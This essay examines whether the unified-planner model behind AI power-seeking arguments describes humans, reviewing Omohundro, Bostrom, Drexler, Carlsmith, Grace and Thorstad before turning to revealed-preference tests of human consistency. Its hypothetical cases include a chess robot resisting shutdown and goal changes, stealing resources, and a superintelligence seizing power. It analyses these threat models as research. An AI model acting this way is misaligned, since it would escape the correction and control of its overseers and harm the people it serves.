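# Do Humans Fit the Unified-Planner Model Used in AI Risk Arguments?

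## The power-seeking argument and the charge that it treats AI as human

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, including power. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. For example, money would help both a woman who wants to breed horses and a neighbor who wants to write a history of Portugal, so a stranger can predict that both would welcome a raise.

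Arguments about the risks of advanced AI use the thesis in this way, to predict the behavior of a system whose goals nobody knows. The reasoning is that power will help the system whatever it wants, so it will have reason to seek power, and people may be in the way. Power here means whatever helps an agent achieve many different goals, such as money, authority, allies, freedom of action and continued existence. It is close to a truism that power, defined this broadly, is useful. Critics dispute the next step, the inference that an AI will notice this and act on it persistently enough to be dangerous. They say this step persuades only someone who is picturing a human being.

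The charge that the power-seeking argument treats AI as human has two versions. In the drive version, critics say that proponents credit AI with evolved urges to survive and dominate. In the template version, critics say that proponents treat AI as a single rational agent, a model theorists first developed to describe people. The two often appear together, but a good answer to the drive version may not answer the template version.

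### Instrumental convergence in Omohundro and Bostrom

The best-known early statement of the argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and his recurring example was a robot that plays chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through the example in detail. The robot has a utility function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, that rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has reason to stop them. It also has reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would pay for chess books and tutors. Because the utility function doesn't penalize theft, the robot's options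 include breaking into computers and robbing banks. The robot would even resist an engineer who wanted to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro later condensed the self-protection part of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

The robot example rests on a further claim that matters for the template version of the charge. In the transcript of his Memphis talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the architecture of a rational economic agent. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Rivals can exploit such a person, so markets and natural selection both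 push agents toward consistency, but only where a competitor is already exploiting the weakness. He thought a system that could inspect and rewrite itself would go further and remove every irrationality it had the resources to remove. Omohundro therefore argued that an advanced AI would become a tidy maximizer of one quantity, rather than simply assuming it.

Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an AI's final goals can't be inferred from its intelligence alone. Bostrom argued that some of its behavior is still predictable, because certain things make an agent more likely to succeed across "a wide range of final goals" and in many different circumstances,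 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed survival, the preservation of one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom hedged more than Omohundro did. On his account, an agent has an instrumental reason to survive if its final goal extends some way into the future. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and one that lacks an easy way to gather resources, or has equally strong competitors, may find that gathering them isn't worth the effort. He also disagreed with Omohundro about inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can take money from a gambler whose probabilities are inconsistent, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting them. His most alarming conclusion applies to the special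 case of a superintelligent system with no serious rival. He thought an extremely wide range of final goals would give such a system reason to acquire resources without limit.

### The drive version

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made the drive version of the charge in its plainest form in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and so reproduce. In their view, intelligence by itself doesn't produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Organisms got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI systems can serve whatever goals their makers set, however intelligent they are.

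Zador and LeCun supported their argument with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance at all. Zador and LeCun took this to suggest that the pursuit of dominance correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence. The comparison shows that considerable intelligence can exist without a struggle for rank, but it doesn't establish whether rank would be useful to an intelligent animal with a long-term goal.

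Other writers denied the premise that AI escapes natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among AI developers already meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. On his account, selection would then favor selfish AI, much as it favored selfish animals. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum, which populations meet to very different degrees. The more the process is steered by foresighted agents, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They compared AI development to the domestication of animals, where breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility and obedience.

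Boudry and Friederich remarked that "biomorphism" might be a better name than anthropomorphism for the mistake of ascribing a hunger for power to machines, since evolved creatures in general are supposed to have such urges. Their reassurance that AI systems would lack these urges depends on humans controlling the selection. If AI systems were to "go feral", reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision, they argued, selection would favor the dominant and the power-hungry, and the danger to human societies would be grave.

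### The reply from usefulness

Proponents answer that their argument never relied on urges. Bostrom opened his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, using an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old pulp magazine covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, which wrongly assumed that a giant insect would find the same things attractive as the human artist. Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not care for its own sake about food, injury, reputation or staying alive. It might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, but it would still have reason to stay in existence so that it could keep counting.

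Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for the same reason, because it suggests a felt tug that willpower may or may not resist. He observed that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. People with all sorts of aims file, without any evolved instinct to do so, to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims.

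This is a sufficient answer to the drive version as Zador and LeCun put it. They explained why an AI would not inherit a desire to dominate, but they did not address whether domination might be useful to it. Boudry and Friederich saw this gap and said that instrumental convergence was outside the scope of their paper.

Boudry returned to the argument alone in March 2026, in an essay that Human Progress also published as *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. He stated his opponents' case fairly, writing that it doesn't require an AI to have malice or emotion, only a little reasoning from ends to means. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." Boudry objected to the word "goal". A chess program has the goal of checkmate in a loose sense, but no chess engine resists a reboot when it is one move from winning. Its goal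 covers a single game, perhaps a single move. The goals of evolved creatures, by contrast, are persistent and "context-invariant", meaning that they stay in force whatever the creature is doing. Boudry argued that only goals of that kind produce a robust interest in survival and resources, and that designers can choose not to install them. Designers can instead tell a system to pursue a target only while it is running and always subject to further instructions.

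Boudry still traced the error to evolution, but he was now disputing the agent's structure rather than an urge. That structure is the subject of the template version.

### The template version

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the fullest statement of the template version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He granted that technical work on AI control carefully leaves out human psychology, modeling an AI as a rational agent without human values, goals or cognitive limits. But these models keep the role a mind plays in a human life, as the one thing that weighs the options and guides the decisions. Drexler pointed out that rational-agent models began as idealizations of human decision-making, and that an agent's decision process still fills "an inherently mind-shaped slot".

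Bostrom had written that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, so nobody should expect an AI to resemble a person. Drexler answered that minds of every sort form a tiny cluster in a larger space of possible intelligent systems. Someone who doesn't expect an AI to resemble a person can still make the larger mistake of assuming that an advanced AI will exist as an individual, exist continuously, learn from its own experience and pursue goals in the world. These traits are optional for an engineered system, though not for an organism.

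Drexler's alternative was a coordinated pool of AI services, each with a limited job. Together they might do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and develop the next generation of AI systems, while none aimed at anything beyond its current task. A translation system, for example, can draw on enormous knowledge without having any goals for what happens after the translation is finished.

Omohundro relied on the expected-utility theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some score. Drexler replied that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. Meeting them is therefore weak evidence that a system will care about the world at large.

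Drexler did not deny that dangerous agents could exist, and he accepted that a wide range of goals would generate the familiar instrumental subgoals. He also took seriously the argument that AI systems tend to drift toward the mind-like form, but he disputed how large a share of capable systems would do so. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he wrote that before AI, every intelligence people had known arose biologically, and that this history shaped their intuitions about what intelligence is. Boudry moved closer to Drexler's position in *What Does AI Want?*, which cited Drexler and described the goals of evolved creatures as fixed drives "tied to a coherent sense of self".

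The kind of agent that Drexler and Boudry criticized can be called a unified planner. It has one consistent and stable set of goals and a long horizon, and its plans for achieving those goals govern its behavior throughout. The reply from usefulness does not answer their objection, because it assumes such an agent. In the tax return example, filing makes sense as a means because the person will still be around next year, with projects that a fine or a court case would disrupt, and can foresee this. The example shows that a unified planner needs no special urge to do what is useful, but it gives no reason to expect such an agent in the first place.

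A footnote by Bostrom shows how much the unified-planner model can contribute to the power-seeking argument. He imagined an expected-utility maximizer whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it might use more resources to check their number and quality again and again, as long as checking sacrifices nothing it values and no other action has higher expected utility. A person given this modest goal would stop, but the agent keeps checking because it must always take the action with the highest expected utility.

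### A human model that may not fit humans

That last observation is also awkward for the template version. Its advocates call the model anthropomorphic because theorists made it by idealizing people, but an idealization can differ greatly from the original. Some critics of the power-seeking argument make this point. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave the usual form of the argument, that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered, "But that’s not how humans operate." She said that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. She saw a closer likeness in big corporations, which the science-fiction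 writer Ted Chiang had suggested really do pursue one goal at all costs.

So Drexler faults the model for being too human, while Mitchell faults it for not being human enough. Boudry's essay includes both views. In the passage about chess, he describes human goals as persistent and context-invariant, but a few paragraphs earlier he writes that human beings "chase a shifting portfolio of subgoals" such as status, sex, safety, food and friendship. He might reconcile the two by saying that survival stays fixed while the rest shifts, but people would then be much less unified than the template. The proponents are no more settled on how closely the model resembles people. Omohundro wrote that his chess robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", which likens it to a person, but a very unusual one. Bostrom noted that people often let their final goals drift and that the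 content of those goals can be inconsistent, but also that people usually seek resources far beyond their basic needs.

According to Bostrom's two remarks, humans may not be unified planners, yet a great many of them pursue money, rank and office. People draw three different conclusions from this. The first is that the charge of anthropomorphism fails, because applying a model that does not describe humans can hardly count as attributing human nature to machines. The second is that power-seeking requires little unity, since divided and inconsistent people manage it, so an AI could be just as divided and still be dangerous. The third, which is closest to Mitchell's, is that the human case supports the critics, because humans are the most intelligent agents anyone has met and mostly carry out a task such as fetching coffee without going on to seek power.

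## What a unified planner is, and which parts the argument needs

Divided and inconsistent people may count for or against the power-seeking argument, depending on how much unity it requires. The unified planner combines at least six properties. Each can exist without most of the others, so an agent may fall well short of the model in one respect and match it in another.

### Six properties

Coherent preferences do not contradict one another, so one ranking of outcomes can describe all the agent's choices. A shopping program that always picks the cheaper of two kettles has coherent preferences, since it will never choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. But it makes no plans, it compares only the two kettles on offer, and its owner can change it to rank kettles by weight instead.

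An agent's goals are stable if it will want next year what it wants now, whether or not those goals fit together. From age twenty to sixty, a man may want both his father's approval and freedom from his father, act on one wish and then the other, and never make a plan for either. His goals hardly change in forty years, yet no single ranking describes his choices.

An agent has a single center of control if one process makes the final decision about everything it does. A small state where an autocrat gives every order meets this definition even if his goals change every week, he plans only for the near future and he abandons most of his projects.

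An agent has a long horizon if it cares about consequences far enough ahead that a sacrifice now can be worth a benefit much later. People can care about the distant future without planning for it. A woman might worry one night about the state of the oceans in 2200 and the next about the debts her great-grandchildren will inherit, and do nothing about either.

Planning drives an agent's behavior when the agent uses a model of the world to predict where different courses of action would lead, then takes the one that scores best by its own criteria. A self-driving taxi does this on every trip, even though its destination changes with each passenger and its criteria don't cover anything that happens after the drop-off.

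Execution coherence is the degree to which an agent carries out a plan it has chosen and does not abandon or undermine it. This is different from making the plan. A man who never backs out of a dare has a high degree of execution coherence. If he accepts dares to swim a river on Friday and eat a jar of chilies on Saturday, he will do both, even though other people thought of them and neither serves any lasting goal of his.

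### Expected-utility maximization

The strictest version of the unified planner is the expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. The scale is the agent's utility function. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, and then adds up the results:

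EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to a parcel arriving by Friday and 0 to it arriving later or never. Handing the parcel to a courier gives a 95 percent chance of success, so the expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Buying the courier company and supervising the delivery would raise the chance to 96 percent and the expected utility to 0.96, so the agent buys the company. A person would think the gain far too small to justify the trouble and expense, but these affect the agent's choice only if its utility function includes them, and here it doesn't.

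Omohundro derived the pursuit of resources from this rule. His chess robot, for example, would seek money and computing power. Only the agent's utility function, or what it must give up to acquire more, can limit this pursuit.

An expected-utility maximizer has coherent preferences by definition, and they are stable as long as its utility function stays fixed. It doesn't need a long horizon, because a utility function can put all its weight on the next ten minutes. It doesn't need a single center of control either, because the definition covers only the agent's choices, not what produces them. Bostrom imagined software agents that copy themselves, swap memories and download skills until the population resembles a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. He suggested that such agents might be told apart by their final values rather than by their bodies or memories.

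Proponents partly derive the stability of goals instead of assuming it, using the same reasoning that leads the chess robot to resist an engineer who wants it to value checkers too. Omohundro expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions and the systems that measure how well they are doing. Bostrom listed exceptions, saying that an agent might change its goals so that others will trust its promises, or drop a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is likely to be worth. He also noted that someone who doesn't care much for children may decide to have a child, foreseeing that they will love the child for its own sake. The reasoning assumes an agent that already plans ahead for its present goals, so an agent that does this only occasionally will protect those goals only occasionally.

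In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous forum writer DragonGod (2023) gave the name "strong coherence" to the combination of unchangeable final goals and choices that approximately maximize one fixed utility function. DragonGod argued that humans and other animals lack it, that their values influence decisions differently in different contexts, and that theorists would have to rethink instrumental convergence if AI systems turn out the same way. DragonGod described the post as low-confidence speculation. One commenter replied that an agent can pursue goals, and its values can gradually stop interfering with one another, without the agent ever becoming a maximizer in all its choices. The power-seeking argument might need such a maximizer, or this looser kind of agent might be enough.

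### Planning without a utility function

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to state the argument without relying on utility functions. The argument concerns systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They have what he called strategic awareness, a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. They also do "agentic planning", which means they make and carry out plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives.

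Carlsmith explained agentic planning by pointing to the thinking people do when they plan and then take a trip from New York to San Francisco, or work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then do it. He allowed that much of what people do may be closer to a reflex, like pulling a hand away from a hot stove. He also took no position on what literally happens in the brain. People come close enough to choosing actions for their predicted outcomes that others can, at least sometimes, predict their behavior on that basis, and he applied the same standard to machines. The Go program AlphaGo meets it, while thermostats and forest fires do not. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, however, because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

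So this version of the argument openly uses humans as a template, as Drexler might have predicted. But Carlsmith took from that template only one activity, which people engage in some of the time, and he listed many things he did not assume. The agent need not have an explicit objective function or plan in all circumstances, and it need not be helpful to think of it as maximizing expected utility. Its objectives may be complicated or short-term, and they may differ from one circumstance to another. It may have no objectives until someone gives it a task.

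The agent may also consist of many interacting parts, none of which is a planner. Carlsmith imagined a company that uses several programs to automate its chief executive's strategic work. One proposes plans, another predicts how each plan would affect long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks plans into tasks. The combination plans how to raise earnings by acceptable means, although no single program does. By this definition, some arrangements of Drexler's limited AI services would be agentic planners too.

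The argument rests on a conditional prediction. Carlsmith held that people should expect a system to seek power by default if three conditions hold: it would be planning for a bad objective in some situation, power would promote that objective there, and its model of the world puts it in a position to recognize this. He treated this as an empirical claim that could fail. For example, a system in charge of an electrical grid might wrongly favor town A over town B and plan cleverly to that end, but never consider plans that involve seeking more power for itself, perhaps because its training had discouraged them. He thought this possible but "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking a useful means it could understand.

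Carlsmith lists switching between a loose and a demanding definition of planning among the likeliest ways for the argument to mislead. It is easy to show that a system plans in the loose sense, but the prediction that a planner will seek power wherever power would help is reasonable only in the demanding sense. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow if the argument starts with the first definition and later relies on the second. His paradigm case doesn't remove this problem, because a traveler can book a flight, check the departure time and pack early without any general tendency to notice and use every means to her ends.

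An agent that plans little may also learn to take control of resources. Carlsmith described an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. It is unclear how much these agents planned. The researchers also seem to have designed the game to see whether such tool use would emerge, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would emerge elsewhere.

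### Execution and incentives

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence. He set out in more detail what an AI would need to seek power in the way people fear, and divided these requirements into agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency requirements begin with the ability to plan, but planning must also drive the AI's behavior in the case at hand. A language model asked for a business plan may write a decent one without choosing its words for their consequences. The plans the AI considers must include one for seeking power, and it needs enough execution coherence to keep following the plan it chooses despite its later priorities. Carlsmith noted that humans often fail this last requirement, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

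The gym resolution is a hard test of execution coherence because the person has to make the right choice again every day. A trip to San Francisco is easier to carry through, since a traveler who has bought a ticket would lose money by staying home. How much execution coherence a bid for power requires will also depend on how it is made. Years of concealment would require a lot, while a single theft might require very little. Carlsmith asked only for "adequate" execution coherence, which allows for this difference.

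His motivation requirements are also modest. At least part of the AI's motivation must concern outcomes in the world, and it must look far enough ahead for the AI to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time. A faster AI could manage with a shorter horizon. By default, Carlsmith had in mind systems that pursue real-world objectives over more than about a month. He saw no strong commercial case for AI with an unlimited horizon, though customers would plausibly want help growing a company over five years. He thought that existing AI agents already made plans, let those plans guide their behavior, followed through on them and aimed at outcomes, at least in weak forms.

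An AI that meets all these requirements might still have no good reason to seek power. The incentive requirement is that seeking power must be its best option overall, given everything it cares about. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of success, and if she succeeds, she must live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how satisfied she is with her present life, how much she wants money she can spend only as a fugitive, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. A change in any of these could change her decision even if her skill at planning stayed the same. Carlsmith made a similar point in 2021, arguing that most people have little reason to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company but would walk across the street to pick up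 a billion-dollar check.

A superintelligent AI that could take over the world easily, by many different routes, would be like the person across the street from the check. It could almost ignore the risk of failure and could probably find a route that avoided whatever it was unwilling to do. Even a slight preference for having power might then be enough to make it try. Carlsmith thought much of the classic literature had concentrated on this extreme case and neglected the harder calculation a weaker AI would face.

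He again declined to assume a consistent utility function or strict expected-value reasoning. His framework does assume that the AI gives more weight to likely outcomes than unlikely ones, and that its motives combine into a choice between seeking power and the best alternative. This requires some coherence within a single decision, but much less across a lifetime of decisions.

### Grace's pseudo-agents

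Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned whether an agent this loosely organized would be dangerous. She argued that people use "goal-directed" for many kinds of system, and that the kind customers want or training produces may not be the kind that makes most goals deadly. Utility maximization clearly does make them deadly, in her view. If one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, each has a reason to take the other's energy supply when either project might fail for lack of energy, even though everything could be a red cube. Grace allowed exceptions for utility functions that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future.

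A system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Grace called machines that push toward goals without maximizing utility "pseudo-agents". Exact maximization would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real goal-directed system, including a person, is a pseudo-agent. She described a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat and continues with one that intelligently controls the windows. A system much further along would upgrade the house, buy research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees.

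Grace thought many useful systems could be less like maximizers than people are. She called these systems weak pseudo-agents. One could build such a system from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever its body is in the hallway. It might reliably tidy a house, but there would be no reason to expect it to discover strange new ways to tidy or to make itself more consistent, because none of its reflexes would lead it to do either. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers, she observed, often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

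She also doubted that an inconsistent agent that corrected itself would necessarily become a maximizer, as Omohundro expected. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them the same. Its preferences still run in a circle, because it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas. The example shows that self-correction can fail, though Grace guessed that failed repairs of this kind are rarer than successful ones.

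Grace's objection is strong against an argument that depends on maximization. It is weaker against Carlsmith's, because his planner is already a pseudo-agent, though unlike the tidying machine, it searches for new ways to reach its objective. Grace also conceded that people, though perhaps not very far along the spectrum, "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming." If so, the danger begins well short of full unity. She regarded the amount of goal-directedness needed for disaster as an empirical question, with an answer somewhere between that of a rock and that of a utility maximizer.

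### From useful power to catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separated three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for existential catastrophe needs this third claim, which is the strongest. Bostrom's standard wording uses the word "implying" to move from usefulness to likely pursuit, and Thorstad found that several later writers defined instrumental convergence by usefulness alone.

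Thorstad remarked that many arguments that agents will pursue whatever is useful to their goals assume that those agents optimize their goals, often in something like the expected-utility sense. He set that problem aside and objected instead that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly any seek total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thought so few seek such control partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

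A unified planner can have several goals. One utility function can give weight to money, fairness and the rule of law, and a maximizer that gives enough weight to fairness will never rob the bank. A less unified person with the same values might rob it in a weak moment. The bank example is therefore a good reason to doubt that power outweighs everything else for most agents, but it doesn't show that divided agents are safer than unified ones.

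Thorstad concluded that defenders of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit must show that AI systems would care very little about disempowering people, or would value something else enough to outweigh the loss. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone would be no reason to expect a catastrophe. In Carlsmith's case of easy takeover, an AI doesn't have to want power as much before it acts, because it faces almost no risks or obstacles. But the takeover would still harm people, and an AI that gave this harm as much weight as Thorstad does would still refuse. How much weight an AI gives to human welfare is a separate matter from how unified it is.

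### The properties each argument needs

The arguments differ most in how unified an agent must be. A maximizer has to evaluate everything by one utility function, while Carlsmith's planner must be unified enough to choose a particular bid for power and carry it out. His planner may have different objectives in different circumstances, but each objective has to last about as long as the plan that serves it. None of the arguments requires one part of the agent to make every decision.

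In the table, "full" means the argument needs the property throughout the agent's behavior. "Partial" means a limited form is enough, such as one that lasts for a single bid for power. "None" means the argument doesn't need the property.

| Property | Omohundro | Bostrom | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith, 2025 | The maximizer argument that Grace criticizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent preferences | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Full |
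| Goals stable over time | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Single center of control | Partial | None | None | None | Partial |
| Long horizon | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Behavior driven by planning | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Execution coherence | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |

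## How consistent human choices are, and how far ahead people plan

Economists can test whether a person's preferences are coherent without knowing what the person wants. They record what the person chose and what else the person could have afforded, then check whether a single ranking could explain all the choices. Psychologists test planning separately, usually with puzzles and board games where they can count how many moves ahead someone looks.

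### Contradictory purchases

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread. In the first week, an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2, and she buys two apples and five loaves. She could have bought five apples and two loaves for $9, with $3 left for more of either, so she appears to prefer the basket with more bread. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she spends her $12 on five apples and two loaves, even though the basket with more bread would now have cost $9. Assuming she prefers more food to less, no single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

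If the two sets of prices kept alternating, a trader could profit from this by buying each basket in the week when it costs $9 and selling it to her in the week when she pays $12 for it. Omohundro expected competition to penalize this kind of waste.

The general form of the test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. One basket is "revealed preferred" to another if the person bought it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases connects the two. GARP requires that if basket xᵢ is revealed preferred to basket xⱼ, then

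pⱼ · xᵢ ≥ pⱼ · xⱼ

where pⱼ stands for the prices when the person bought xⱼ, and each side is the cost of a basket at those prices. In other words, nobody should buy the less preferred basket when the preferred one is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices obeys GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced it, with more always counting as better.

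GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single careless choice can mean failing it. Afriat therefore also proposed an efficiency index, which shrinks all of a person's budgets by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. If the shopper's budget is cut from $12 to $9, the basket she turned down would use up all of it, so her choices no longer conflict. Her score is 9/12, or 0.75. A score of 0.95 would mean that some utility function ranks each basket she chose above every alternative that was more than 5 percent cheaper. Economists developed the index for people, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using it on AI models too.

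### Consistency in the laboratory and the supermarket

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would count and that each had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid her €0.25 for each point she earned in it. The researchers used many budgets that crossed one another, because choices from budgets that never cross can't contradict each other.

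The average score was 0.881, which means that participants' budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average before their choices became consistent. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than people with low incomes, and people with high education scored 2.6 points higher than people with low education. Men scored 2.4 points higher than women, and the youngest group scored 5.1 points higher than the oldest. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though their test was stricter because it had 50 rounds.

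People can score high while choosing badly. A participant who put every point in the same account in every round would score a perfect 1, even though that account would be the more expensive one in many rounds. Both accounts were equally likely to pay, so in those rounds she could have had a better gamble for the same budget, whatever her attitude to risk. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts had swapped places, and the average score fell to 0.733. Even a perfect score on the original test wouldn't make someone an expected-utility maximizer, because GARP doesn't require people to weight outcomes by their probabilities.

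Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. Their main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of the person most involved in managing each household's money. After they adjusted for income, education, occupation, age and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The association changed little when they added controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. It was less certain when they measured wealth in euros instead of on a logarithmic scale. People with higher scores were also more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law made a good investment.

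The researchers concluded that the test measures an ability to make good decisions across different areas of life. Their data fit this conclusion but don't rule out the possibility that some unmeasured trait makes people both wealthier and better at the task. The researchers also observed each person making only one kind of decision.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the same people's choices in two settings. They used two years of supermarket records for 1,055 regular customers of a chain in southern China, and invited these customers to do a version of the two-account task. The average consistency scores were almost identical, 0.941 in the task and 0.946 for purchases of meat and vegetables. Few simulated random choosers scored above 0.9, only 1.5 percent in the task and 6.2 percent in the supermarket. Yet a customer's score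 in one setting did not predict her score in the other.

The type of decision explains part of this result. Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three tasks, about risky choices, sharing money with a stranger and buying food, and found that scores were weakly to moderately correlated across the tasks. Within the supermarket, scores for different foods or different years were largely unrelated. Shopping also varied with the season, the time of day and discounts, so some apparent contradictions may come from people wanting different meals in July and January. By a stricter test, which compared each person's choices with a reshuffled version of them, 77 percent of customers came close to maximizing utility in the two-account task, but only 23 percent did in the supermarket.

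These results don't remove the association in the Dutch wealth finding, but they make it harder to interpret as evidence of one general ability. They also suggest that people's preferences are fairly orderly within a particular kind of choice, but that no single faculty keeps all their choices in order. A unified planner would need one ranking that covers groceries, gambles and every other choice.

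### Preference reversals

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people can contradict themselves even when they face only two options. In one pair, a safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while a long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

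Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit preference reversal as it applied to economics. One possible explanation was that people answer carelessly when no money is at stake. But people who chose the safe bet gave the long shot a higher price 56 percent of the time without real payoffs and about 70 percent of the time with them. Reversals in the opposite direction were much rarer, at about 13 percent with real payoffs, so random mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

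Grether and Plott wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". That conclusion seems too strong, because people's choices in the budget experiments were far more orderly than random choices would be. Collins and James (2015) noted that the reversals persisted through all of Grether and Plott's changes to the method, but that Cox and Grether made them less frequent in 1996. A more modest explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. The size of the prize has less influence when they choose between the bets.

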